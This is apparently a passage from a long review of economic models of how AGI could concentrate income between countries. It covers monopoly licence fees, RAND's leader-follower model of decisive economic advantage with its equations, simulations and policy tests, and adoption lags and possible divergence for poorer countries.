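*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) adds that a single seller would have power over wages as well as prices. In its model, AI can do the same work as some workers, so their wages adjust to the price of AI, and the seller accounts for this when setting the price. A government can remove the monopoly profit by capping the price at the competitive level or taxing the whole profit. It may find either difficult when the seller is abroad, since the seller can refuse to supply the country or collect the profit elsewhere.

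*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) estimates that if a country such as Britain imports its AI, the foreign owner could collect a licence fee worth about 13% of the country's output every year. Corporate tax would raise little from the fee because local firms deduct it as a cost. If the owner spent the money on British companies and property, it would eventually own about 70% of the country's capital. If its pricing power also grew as automation spread, the fee would reach about a quarter of output, and foreign ownership would reach 82% of capital.

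The 70% figure assumes that the owner reinvests everything. If the owner spends the fees on British goods, it acquires no capital, but Britain invests less and British output is about a quarter lower. Wossnig also chose the size of the fee rather than estimating it. The tax comparison is less sensitive to this choice. A 10% levy on AI revenue reduces foreign ownership from 70% to about 50%, and a 30% tax on the licence fees, paid out to citizens, reduces it to 40%.

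These results are relevant to whether American companies could gradually buy up the world's factories, a question Davidson leaves open. If they did, the United States could receive most of the world's income even while other countries still produced most of the world's output.

A single seller could also slow the spread of AI by forbidding customers to use its AI to copy its other products, since such copying would lose it money. Competing sellers would be less likely to do so, because each would fear losing the customer. Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company might start with $1 trillion of machines and factories, compared with about $400 trillion elsewhere, and have nine months before a competitor matched its AI. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, it would have to double its stock of machines every month. Davidson estimates that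 doubling would take about a year immediately after AGI, which is far too slow. He later judged success more plausible, because the company might first use AI to improve its own software very quickly, but he still considers it unlikely.

### The next split

Countries might also refuse to join a bloc because some of its members could later outgrow the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer a rule that nobody ever splits off.

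Davidson offers several reasons why this might not stop them. Some may take the risk, and AI might make binding promises possible. He finds two other reasons more convincing. A bloc that forms around a shared ideology such as democracy may have no similar cause to divide it later. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from leaving.

In an American-led alliance, the United States would produce about half of the bloc's output, so even a small further gain would allow it to outgrow its allies. They would have good reason to ask for guarantees, or a share in the technology, before they helped to exclude anyone else.

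### Resources in space

A lead based on faster growth might end when the leader reaches the limits of technology and the others catch up. Davidson suggests that a country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could in principle raise its output a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials.

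If countries claimed these resources in proportion to their output, a country with 90% of world output would take 90% of them. Its share of output would not rise, but the others could no longer catch up by copying its technology. A country with 60% could increase its share only if being first let it claim more than 60% of the resources, for instance by occupying the best sites before others arrived. Davidson considers this possible but doesn't try to settle the question. Other countries would have reason to resist before the leader got that far.

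## When an early lead becomes permanent: RAND's leader and follower model

Davidson leaves open whether other countries would copy the leader's technology faster than the leader pulls ahead. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which RAND published in February 2026, models this contest mathematically. A leader and a follower both have AGI, but the leader has a head start of between three months and two years. The model calculates whether that lead fades or grows.

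Sytsma calls a lead a decisive economic advantage if it reinforces itself, so that the follower cannot catch up by ordinary means such as copying and investing more. The term adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which is an advantage large enough for world domination. Sytsma's version concerns only income, so a country could have it without being able to coerce anyone.

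### Four gaps

The model tracks the leader's advantage in four things:

- **Technology (x):** how much a given amount of labour produces, whether people or AI agents supply it.
- **Deployment (z):** how much the economy's use of AI agents adds to its labour.
- **Hardware (h):** the chips, data centres and power available to run the agents.
- **Capital (k):** other machines, equipment and buildings per person.

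Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs. A gap of 0.1 means the leader is about 10% ahead, 0.69 means it has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gaps can differ widely. The best American AI model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to a Stanford report described by MeriTalk (2026), but the United States had over ten times as many data centres as any other country.

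The gap in income per person, y, follows from the production function, with a capital share α of 0.3:

y = α × k + (1 − α) × (x + z)

Once the head start is over, three equations determine how the gaps change each year:

change in x = λ_x × x + β × z

change in z = λ_z × z + ρ × x

change in h = λ_h × h + μ × y

The three λs (lambdas) are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink without influence from the others. They are negative if the follower tends to catch up. At −0.14, for example, a gap halves in about five years. The other terms link the gaps. β (beta) measures learning by doing, which is how much a bloc's AI improves through the data and experience gained from using it widely. ρ (rho) measures how strongly better technology encourages firms to use more of it. μ (mu) measures how much extra hardware a richer bloc builds.

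Hardware also limits deployment. If the deployment gap z exceeds the hardware gap h, a further term pushes z back down. The equations for income and technology then use h instead of z, because a bloc can earn and learn only from the agents it has the hardware to run.

Sytsma models capital in two ways. If it adjusts fast, firms immediately invest until the return on capital equals its cost. If that cost is the same in both blocs, k equals x + z, and the income gap is simply x + z. If capital adjusts slowly, its gap moves towards the income gap by a fraction δ each year, where δ is the share of capital that wears out:

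change in k = δ × (y − k)

### A lead that grows without self-improving AI

Suppose hardware is plentiful and capital adjusts quickly. The leader is ahead by 0.1 in both technology and deployment, so its income gap is 0.2, which makes it 22% richer. Both λ_x and λ_z are −0.2.

Each gap shrinks by 20% a year as the follower catches up, but it also grows because of the other gap. If β and ρ are 0.1, the other gap adds back 10% a year, so both gaps shrink by about 10% a year and the leader is only 3% richer than the follower after 20 years. If β and ρ are 0.3, the other gap adds 30% a year, so both gaps grow by about 10% a year and the leader is 4.4 times as rich as the follower after 20 years.

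The general condition covers gaps of different sizes. The technology gap holds steady when learning replaces what the follower copies, which happens when x = β × z / (−λ_x). At that level, the deployment gap grows if ρ × x is larger than −λ_z × z. Putting the first expression into the second gives

βρ > λ_x × λ_z

In the example, the right side is 0.04. The left side is 0.01 when β and ρ are both 0.1, and 0.09 when they are both 0.3.

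The lead grows because wider use improves the technology, which encourages even wider use. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. The lead grows even though the follower copies the leader's technology throughout, and AI does not have to improve itself for this to happen.

The difference in growth rates also increases. In the diverging example, the leader grows about 2 percentage points a year faster than the follower at first and 15 points faster after 20 years. Nothing in the equations limits this increase. Sytsma notes that if the follower caught up more quickly as the gap widened, the gap could become very large but would eventually stop growing.

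### The hardware loop

A shortage of hardware soon limits the flywheel. In the diverging example, the deployment gap grows 10% a year. If λ_h is also −0.2, the hardware gap can grow that fast only if μ is at least 0.15. The highest value Sytsma considers is 0.1, which represents spending 10% of GDP on AI infrastructure.

Once hardware is scarce, the lead depends on a different loop. A richer bloc buys more hardware and runs more agents, which improves its technology and raises its income again. The lead then grows if

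βμ > λ_x × (λ_h + μ)

With β at 0.3 and both λs at −0.2, μ has to exceed 0.08. The table shows the results for a leader that starts 22% richer, with a hardware gap of 0.1 in the last two rows:

| β and ρ | Hardware | Leader's income after 20 years (follower = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | plentiful | 1.03 |
| 0.3 | plentiful | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | scarce, μ = 0.05 | 1.09 |
| 0.3 | scarce, μ = 0.10 | 1.47 |

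Scarce hardware slows the leader in the last two rows, but the lead still grows if the leader reinvests enough. The lead could grow even if the follower copies the technology easily. Sytsma gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model appeared in January 2025 to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Such efficiency can close a technology gap without closing the gap in data centres.

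Sytsma's range for μ may be too low. If both blocs spent the same share of output on hardware, the hardware gap would move towards the income gap, just as the capital gap does. In the example, μ would then be 0.2, the same size as λ_h. The right side of the condition would be zero, so any learning from deployment would make the lead grow. This happens because returns don't diminish when agents can replace workers. A bloc with better technology gets more output from each investment and can keep growing faster as long as its technology is better.

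Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a similar loop, in which AI raises output and the output pays for more computing power. They expect this loop to work more slowly than the one in which AI speeds up AI research. They also note that AI companies currently get most of their funds from investors rather than revenue, so a country's hardware can grow much faster than its income.

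Sytsma illustrates the model with four scenarios, each with a six-month head start. The last column gives the yearly change in the income gap that the equations eventually produce:

| Scenario | λ_x | β | ρ | μ | Change in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −20% |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | −2% |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | +17% |
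| Intelligence explosion | +0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | +15% |

In the "stable gap" scenario, the gap would widen if hardware were plentiful, because βρ (0.08) exceeds λ_x × λ_z (0.02), but scarce hardware makes it close slowly instead. Hardware also runs short in the "development flywheel" scenario, but there the gap keeps growing because the leader reinvests a lot.

### Why slow capital only delays the outcome

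When capital adjusts slowly, a lead in technology and deployment at first raises income by only 70% of its full effect. The rest follows as the leader builds more machines. In the example with plentiful hardware and β and ρ at 0.3, if 10% of capital wears out each year, the leader is 3.4 times as rich after 20 years instead of 4.4 times, and it reaches 4.4 times about two years later.

Slow capital cannot stop this divergence because k does not appear in the equations for technology and deployment. Slow capital matters more when hardware is scarce, because a leader with less income buys less hardware. Sytsma treats this case as more complicated, but if technology doesn't reinforce itself, the condition for a growing lead is the same as with fast capital, because the capital gap eventually catches up with the income gap.

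### The simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with inputs drawn at random, 500 times for each combination of head start and capital speed. In the table, "lead grows" covers runs where the lead is self-reinforcing but stays below 100-fold for 20 years.

| Head start | Capital | Lead fades | Lead grows | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
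| 3 months | slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The lead fades in about a fifth of runs, however long the head start. When the lead does grow to 100-fold, a longer head start gets it there sooner. In the middle group, the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, so a self-reinforcing lead need not become dominant within that time.

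A leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to become 100 times as rich in 20 years. If the leader then spent 10% of its output on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached this gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology, meaning a positive λ_x. The hardware loop drove another 80, and the flywheel alone drove 2. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing technology took only three years. Sytsma concludes that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions".

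### How much the inputs decide

The simulations support that conclusion only weakly, because most of the result comes from the range for one input, λ_x. Sytsma draws λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about five draws out of eight. When λ_x is positive, the technology gap grows by itself and deployment can only add to it, so the lead grows whatever the other inputs are.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a positive λ_x, meaning that technology is self-reinforcing, and 78% of these reach the 100-fold gap. Only about 5% of the other 1,500 do. The range used for λ_x implies a 62.5% chance of self-reinforcing technology. Someone who put that chance at 20% would conclude that a 100-fold gap has about a 20% chance too. The model also finds that the other loops can make a lead grow but rarely make it enormous within 20 years, and this result depends less on the probability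 of self-reinforcing technology.

When λ_x is positive, the gaps soon become unrealistically large. If λ_x is 0.25, its average positive value, an initial technology gap of 0.1 makes the leader's technology 2.8 million times as good as the follower's after 20 years, even without help from deployment. At 0.50, the ratio would have 957 digits. Such runs would pass almost any threshold, which helps to explain why lowering the threshold from 100-fold to 50-fold changes the results by only about one percentage point.

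#### Where the 0.50 comes from

Sytsma bases the upper limit on Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If AI software now doubles in efficiency every six months, it grows at a rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the economy's technology, and that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra progress from the follower:

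0.5 × 0.25 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53

But this is a constant amount added to the leader's annual technology growth. In the model, λ_x multiplies the gap, so the leader's extra growth keeps rising as it gets further ahead. The two give the same extra growth only when the gap is exactly 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. A constant advantage of 0.53 a year would also open up an enormous gap, but the advantage would end once the follower had automated its own research.

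#### Does AI progress reinforce itself?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could accelerate without more researchers or chips if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, which is probably too high because it relies on reports from Anthropic engineers that AI made them four times as productive. However, the gain per point appears to be increasing.

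Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, likewise conclude that AI is still below the threshold but probably approaching it. They add that once AI does all AI research, progress would accelerate if a measure called the returns to research effort is above 1, and they cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI. Those estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), in which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill warn that the range of estimates includes values below 1 and that the data are poor.

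Accelerating AI research would not be enough to make λ_x positive, because x measures the technology of the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may first accelerate at tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, while the broader abilities that raise output do not accelerate similarly. The leader would also have to add to its technology faster than the follower copied it. Ord (2026) expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*), but Chan and colleagues say diffusion could help preserve the balance of power.

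Self-reinforcement also may not last for the 20 years over which Sytsma keeps λ_x constant. With a positive λ_x, the ratio between the two blocs' technology grows faster than exponentially, though more slowly than in Davidson's formula. Ord expects any such acceleration to end when developers can no longer shorten the time between one generation of AI and the next. Cunningham and colleagues also describe temporary "growth spurts", which stop when AI has improved the parts of its own development that it is good at and the other parts limit further progress.

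#### The other inputs

The head start is very large in many runs. On average, it adds 0.5 a year to each of the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware. After 24 months, the leader is ahead by about 1 in each, which makes it over seven times as rich with fast capital, before the loops add anything. A three-month head start of the same strength makes it only 1.3 times as rich.

Sytsma has some evidence for λ_z and λ_h, such as how quickly people adopted smartphones and how long companies take to build chip factories and data centres. There is no evidence for β and ρ, so Sytsma draws both from the whole range between 0 and 1. The flywheel condition holds in about 86% of draws with a negative λ_x. The lead grows in only about 44% of these draws, mainly because hardware becomes scarce. Lower values of β would make the lead grow less often.

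The 100-fold gaps are also hard to reconcile with Sytsma's 2025 estimates. At Agent World's median growth rate, a country with AGI would be only about 1.7 times as rich after 20 years as one with no AI. In half of the 2026 model's runs, the leader becomes at least 100 times as rich as a follower that also has AGI. In the earlier model, ideas get harder to find, while in most runs of the later one, technological leads reinforce themselves.

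### What the follower can do

Sytsma tests two policies on the runs that reached a 100-fold gap to see whether they might have prevented it. Each policy starts when the leader is five times as rich as the follower and lasts until year 20.

"Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. At medium strength, it lowers λ_x by 0.04 and λ_h by 0.02, cuts β and μ by a fifth, and makes scarce hardware a tighter limit on deployment. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. At medium strength, it lowers λ_z by 0.02 and cuts ρ by a fifth and β by a tenth. The weak versions make these changes half as large, and the strong versions make them one and a half times as large.

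The delays in the table refer to runs that still reach a 100-fold gap:

| Policy | Strength | Prevented, self-reinforcing technology | Delay in years | Prevented, other runs | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | weak | 3.0% | 0.4 | 30.1% | 2.6 |
| Denial | medium | 6.2% | 0.9 | 67.5% | 4.9 |
| Denial | strong | 11.5% | 1.3 | 92.8% | 6.9 |
| Containment | weak | 0.3% | 0.0 | 9.6% | 0.4 |
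| Containment | medium | 0.6% | 0.0 | 14.5% | 0.8 |
| Containment | strong | 0.8% | 0.1 | 19.3% | 1.3 |

Denial does little against self-reinforcing technology because it barely changes λ_x. Only 8% of the positive draws are below 0.04, so in most runs λ_x stays positive and the lead keeps growing. Containment does not reduce λ_x. A policy that cut λ_x by 0.3 would look far more effective. Sytsma chose the size of each change and did not estimate it from the effects of real policies.

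Denial works better in the other runs because it weakens several links in the hardware loop at once, and a small change is often enough to turn a growing lead into a shrinking one. These percentages come from only about 80 runs.

Sytsma also varied when denial starts and concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully, but the results do not clearly show this. If technology reinforces itself, starting strong denial early rather than at a fivefold gap roughly doubles its success rate, from 11.5% to about 25%, while going from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap nearly quadruples the rate. In the other runs, starting strong denial somewhat later makes little difference.

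Under the model's equations, a policy that makes the gaps start to shrink will eventually close them, however large they have become. Any other policy only delays their growth. A "permanent" lead therefore lasts only while the model's inputs stay the same. The model doesn't include a point of no return, such as the leader buying up the follower's companies.

Real followers would also find denial much harder than the model suggests. In the model, the follower loses nothing by denial and the leader never retaliates. The United States restricts chip exports to China, but it is ahead in AI. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income would have less power to cut off supplies, unless it or its allies controlled something essential, such as ASML's machines.

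Both policies hold the leader back. The follower could instead try to catch up faster, for instance by copying or through an agreement to share technology, which would make λ_x more negative. In the example with plentiful hardware and β and ρ at 0.3, λ_x would have to fall from −0.2 to below −0.45 for the lead to fade. Sytsma does not test such a policy.

### Human work, trade and total output

The model assumes that AGI can replace people in any job. In an appendix, Sytsma instead assumes an elasticity of substitution above one between AI and human labour. Deploying AGI then adds less to output while people still do much of the work, but the effect approaches the main model's once AI labour is plentiful. A lead can still become permanent, though perhaps at a different speed.

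This would change if the elasticity were below one, as it is between Jones and Tonetti's weak links. Suppose AI agents already supply 100 times as much labour as people. With an elasticity of 2, 10% more agents increase effective labour by about 9%. With an elasticity of one half, they increase it by only 0.1%, because human work limits the total. A lead in deployment would then bring hardly any extra income to reinvest in hardware. A lead in technology would still matter, since x makes human work more productive too.

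In the model, the two blocs do not trade, and there are no other countries that could act as allies, customers or suppliers. Sytsma acknowledges that the follower might benefit from buying the leader's AI products and might then have less reason to develop its own. The model also assumes that neither bloc loses control of its AI.

The equations use income per person, so the leader's share of output under a 100-fold gap also depends on population. The leader would produce 99% of the two blocs' combined output if their populations were equal, and 96% if the follower had four times as many people.

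Total output does not appear in the equations, so the model cannot show whether cooperation would make the world richer. Suppose the leader produces 500, a follower with the same population produces 100, and denial cuts the leader's output to 300. The gap narrows from fivefold to threefold, which counts as a success in the model, although the follower is no richer and the world has lost a third of its output. If the two countries instead agreed to share technology and both doubled their output, the gap would still be fivefold and the model would show no benefit.

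## Countries that adopt late

Most countries are not racing to build AGI and will have to get it from those that are. In August 2026 Latham-Proença, a grant-maker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, published a model of how much income countries would lose by getting AGI late. It covers the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, which it counts as part of the frontier. In the model, these countries eventually get the same boost to growth as the frontier, but some years later. Cooperation here means anything that shortens the delay.

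### When a machine becomes cheaper than a worker

Firms in the model automate a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), the post that accompanies the model, gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, so the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, a worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000 by using the robot.

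Comparing wages alone exaggerates how much cheaper labour is in poorer countries. A Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of what a Seattle accountant earns, but also processes fewer accounts a year, so the cost per account differs by much less. The model therefore compares the labour cost of a given amount of work. It also assumes that machines cost more in poorer countries because of high interest rates, scarce foreign currency, tariffs, unreliable power and a lack of engineers.

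As machines get cheaper everywhere, a poorer country automates each task once the fall in cost has made up for its disadvantage. This takes

D = h × log2(R)

D is the adoption lag in years, and h is the time machine costs take to halve. R measures the poorer country's disadvantage as its ratio of machine cost to labour cost, divided by the same ratio at the frontier. If R is 8 and h is three years, the poorer country has to wait for three halvings, so D is nine years. In Latham-Proença's central case, R is about 10 and D is 10 years.

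Faster progress in AI shortens the lag, D. If costs halved every 18 months, D would be five years, and the frontier would also automate twice as fast. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about whether copying would speed up along with invention. In this model it would, because falling costs drive both, but only if R stays the same, and power grids and engineering schools may not improve any faster than they do now.

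The formula omits another cause of delay. AI is better at cognitive work than physical work, and physical work makes up a larger share of the economy in a country like Mali, which depends on farming and mining, than in the United States.

### How a delay becomes an income gap

Latham-Proença isolates the effect of the delay by comparing two paths for the same group of countries. Without AI, the countries would grow 2.5% a year on both paths. On the prompt path, AI starts adding a boost b to their annual growth when it does so at the frontier. On the late path, the same boost starts D years later.

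At any moment, the late adopter has received everything that the prompt adopter had received D years earlier. It is missing only the boost from the last D years:

ln(prompt income / late income) = total of b over the last D years

The total starts at zero and increases as automation spreads. Once the prompt adopter has had the full boost, B, for D years, the total is B × D and stops growing. The final income ratio is therefore

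prompt income / late income = e^(B × D)

In the central case, frontier growth rises over 15 years from 2% to the 18% that Korinek and Suh calculated for full automation. B is then 16 percentage points, or 0.16, and with a lag of 10 years the ratio is e^1.6, or 4.95. The gap reaches this size in year 25. (The formula treats growth as continuous. If 2% and 18% are ordinary yearly increases, the ratio is about 4.3.)

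| Case | B, percentage points | D, years | Final income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 16 | 10 | 4.95 |
| Shorter lag | 16 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Longer lag | 16 | 20 | 24.5 |
| Machines take over three quarters of remaining tasks | 10.1 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Machines take over half of remaining tasks | 5.7 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Frontier growth of 4.6%, the median in Sytsma's Agent World | 2.6 | 10 | 1.3 |

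Starting income and ordinary growth cancel out of the ratio, and the length of the frontier's transition doesn't affect it. If full automation took 30 years instead of 15, the gap would open more slowly but end up just as large.

Late adopters still gain a lot in absolute terms. Average income in these countries starts at $4,200 per person. After 25 years, under the central assumptions, it would be about $7,800 without AI, $22,000 with late adoption and $108,000 with prompt adoption. The income gap between the frontier and the late adopters would grow to about 4.4 times its current size. This is slightly less than 4.95 because poorer countries have faster ordinary growth in the model.

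Latham-Proença estimates the total income lost to the ten-year delay at $1.25 quadrillion in present value, more than 11 times the world's current annual output. Shortening the delay to nine years would recover $42.6 trillion of that. Both figures assume that the takeoff happens.

### How well founded the inputs are

B depends on two numbers, and little evidence supports either. One is the borrowed 18%, and the other is the share of tasks that machines will eventually take over. Latham-Proença has "no useful point estimate" for this share and uses 100% because the exercise is about the consequences of a strong takeoff. The share could be lower if robots remain clumsy, if regulators forbid automation, or if people keep paying for human teachers, carers and performers.

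The lag has the best support. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018) estimated when 25 technologies reached 139 countries. Slow adopters got the internet and personal computers about six years after fast adopters, and mobile phones about eight years later. Latham-Proença adds a few years because poorer countries also use a technology less once they have it. On average, non-Western countries use these technologies 47% as intensively as Western ones.

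But the six to eight years come from consumer and office technologies, which are cheaper to install than robots and power stations. Across all 25 technologies, the spread between fast and slow adopters is 74 years. Latham-Proença gives "real weight" to lags of 15 and 20 years. The cost formula also gives a lag of 10 years, but this is hardly independent support, because nobody has measured the tenfold cost disadvantage used in it.

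Treating less intensive use as a few extra years of delay may also be too optimistic. If poorer countries never automated more than half of the remaining tasks while frontier countries automated all of them, the poorer countries' growth boost would stay at 5.7 percentage points instead of 16. The income ratio would then keep doubling about every seven years. Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the divergence in incomes since the mid-19th century to differences in how intensively countries used technology.

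### Whether the gap would close

Nothing in the model closes the gap. After year 25, all countries grow at the full rate, but late adopters stay at about a fifth of the income they could have had. Latham-Proença leaves open what would happen in reality.

If the boost is temporary, the gap closes by itself. For example, if frontier growth fell back to 2% in year 25, late adopters would keep the full boost for another ten years and end up where prompt adoption would have taken them. A fixed delay therefore causes a permanent gap only if AI raises the growth rate permanently. If AI instead causes a one-time rise in the level of output, whatever its size, late adopters get the same gain later but lose the income in between. If frontier growth keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening.

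Full automation would remove one reason for late adopters to grow faster than the leading countries. In standard growth theory, countries with little capital grow faster because returns to capital diminish. In a fully automated economy those returns no longer diminish, so late adopters would have to catch up by copying ideas for free. But in Latham-Proença's model, growth comes mostly from machines, which have to be bought.

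### Why poorer countries could fall behind without a delay

Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), find that incomes diverge even if AI improves everywhere at once. They model a rich and a poor region and double the productivity of "robots", their word for all AI and automation, in both. The rich region gains more because it already uses more robots, and it uses more because its wages are higher:

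robots per worker, rich region / poor region = (rich wage / poor wage)^σ

The exponent σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers. If wages are ten times as high in the rich region as in the poor one, the rich region has 10 times as many robots per worker when σ is 1 and 1,000 times as many when σ is 3. The rich region's GDP eventually rises by 39% and the poor region's by much less if σ is 3, but both gain equally if σ is 1. Alonso and colleagues roughly estimate σ from data on industrial robots in 43 countries, where a 1% higher wage goes with about 1.65% more robots per worker.

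The better robots also raise the return on investment in the rich region, which draws savings out of the poor one. With a σ of 3, the poor region's stock of ordinary machines shrinks for a long time and its GDP falls temporarily. But its savers own claims on foreign robots, and the interest eventually lets the region consume more than it produces. A government that stopped savings from leaving would prevent most of the fall in GDP, but its people would lose almost all of the long-run gain in consumption.

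Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, examine how automation affects countries that export goods made with cheap labour. In their simplest model, world output is Y = K^α × L^(1 − α), where K is capital and L is labour. A poor country owns no capital and exports handmade goods, such as textiles, so its income depends on the wage, (1 − α) × Y / L. Automation raises α, which increases world output but lowers labour's share of it. Suppose the world has two units of capital per unit of labour and α rises from 0.35 to 0.45. World output rises by 7%, but the wage falls by 9%, so the poor country loses in absolute terms.

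This loss need not last. Higher returns lead people to accumulate more capital, which makes labour scarcer relative to capital and pushes the wage back up. If capital and labour are the only inputs, workers normally end up better off. If production also requires scarce natural resources, wages can stay lower permanently. If machines can replace workers entirely, as AGI could, the long-run gains go to the owners of natural resources. That would help poor countries that export minerals, unless AI also reduces demand for those minerals.

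Countries have also used cheap labour to gain manufacturing experience. South Korea and other East Asian countries began with simple manufactured exports, then used the earnings and experience to make more complex products. Korinek and Stiglitz expect exports of this kind to no longer be enough to make a country rich. The loss would be greatest in Africa, which Alonso and colleagues expected to supply more than half of the growth in the world's labour force by 2030.

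How late adopters fare depends largely on which workers AI replaces. In a two-good version of Alonso and colleagues' model, the poor region produces only the good that needs more unskilled labour. When robots replace unskilled workers, the price of that good falls, and the region's GDP can fall permanently. If robots replaced skilled workers instead, the price would rise and trade would favour the poor region. Today's AI is closer to the second case because it is better at office work than at manual work. Coefficient Giving accepts that the argument for divergence is much weaker if AI cannot automate physical work, because poorer countries could then specialise in it. But the World Bank warns that developing economies that lag in AI adoption risk "premature de-professionalization", with fewer opportunities to create highly skilled jobs.

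### A permanent periphery

Advanced economies could also fall behind. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that any country without a leading AI developer may end up permanently on the edge of the world economy. Such countries would keep growing, but their exports would buy a shrinking share of what the leaders produce, and they would have little power over decisions that affect them.

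The first step in the argument is that countries outside the United States can no longer count on access to the best AI. American developers and their government have reasons to serve domestic customers first: computing power is scarce, foreign buyers may misuse a model, and rivals can train their own models on its answers. When Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, the initial list included no firms or governments outside the United States. By late May, according to Leicht, a few American firms had a two-month head start in using the most capable model.

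In Latham-Proença's formula, a two-month lag would cost only about 3% of income, even with a boost of 16 points. Access delays would have to become much longer to matter as much as slow adoption. Leicht's concern is stronger in areas such as cyberwarfare and financial trading, where AI systems compete directly and the second-best system may lose every time.

Second, governments will respond by protecting their own AI industries, which makes matters worse. If local firms have to use inferior AI, their products become uncompetitive, and the government then has to protect those firms too. Taiwan and South Korea sheltered their industries successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world and could later reopen. A country that shelters its industries while the rest of the world speeds up will find reopening harder every year.

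### Cheap models and leapfrogging

The opposing case starts from how easily software spreads. Someone in Benin can use a new version of ChatGPT as soon as it comes out, and models that anyone can download cost little beyond the computing power to run them. Poorer countries have also skipped stages of technology before. *AI won't be the next leapfrog miracle* (Mousa 2026) notes that mobile networks spread in much of sub-Saharan Africa even though fewer than one adult in fifty there had a landline. AI could likewise supply expertise that a country lacks, such as diagnoses where there are few doctors.

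Mousa nevertheless expects poor countries to gain less than rich ones, and there is evidence that access is not the main obstacle. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) studied how long countries stay in the bottom group for each of three ingredients of growth. The average is 16 years for capital per worker, 32 for education and 44 for productivity, which is how well a country uses its capital and education. Countries therefore take longer to learn to use machines and schooling well than to acquire them.

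Countries with above-median education take an average of 28 years to leave the lowest productivity group, while the others take 79. Imam and Temple do not claim that education causes the difference, because more educated countries also tend to have better management, finance and government. They give the example of early tractors in Africa, which often stood idle for lack of fuel, credit and repair shops.

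Mobile phones quickly raised productivity among fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala, who used them to compare prices before choosing where to land their catch. A lack of information had held the fishermen back, and a phone was enough to fix that. Cheap AI models could raise productivity as quickly where the missing input is advice. They would do much less where a firm also needs robots and reliable electricity, which account for much of the lag in Latham-Proença's model.

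### What could shorten the lag

The lag formula can be used to value policies. Halving a country's cost disadvantage, R, shortens its lag by one halving time, or three years in the central case, and reduces the final income ratio from 4.95 to about 3.1.

Cheaper credit alone might do this. A $100,000 machine that loses 10% of its value a year costs $30,000 a year at an interest rate of 20%, and $15,000 at 5%. If lenders would otherwise charge the higher rate because of the risk, a government or donor would have to cover the $15,000 difference each year for each machine. Economists quoted in Scoop's *Economists Urge Action To Prevent ‘AI Poverty Traps’* propose grants, loans and investment incentives to cover upfront costs, but warn that aid has often made countries dependent.

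Latham-Proença has not yet proposed specific policies but promises a follow-up. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend public investment in digital networks and education, and shorter patents in developing countries. These would cost innovators little, because most of their profits come from rich countries, but shorter patents would not give access to AI systems that companies keep secret. Poorer countries could also set up a joint competition authority to limit what foreign technology companies charge. Imam and Temple would favour AI that makes it cheaper to learn and apply new methods over policies that only widen access. Alonso and colleagues also recommend raising skills and productivity, and consider large transfers between countries much less plausible than redistribution within them.

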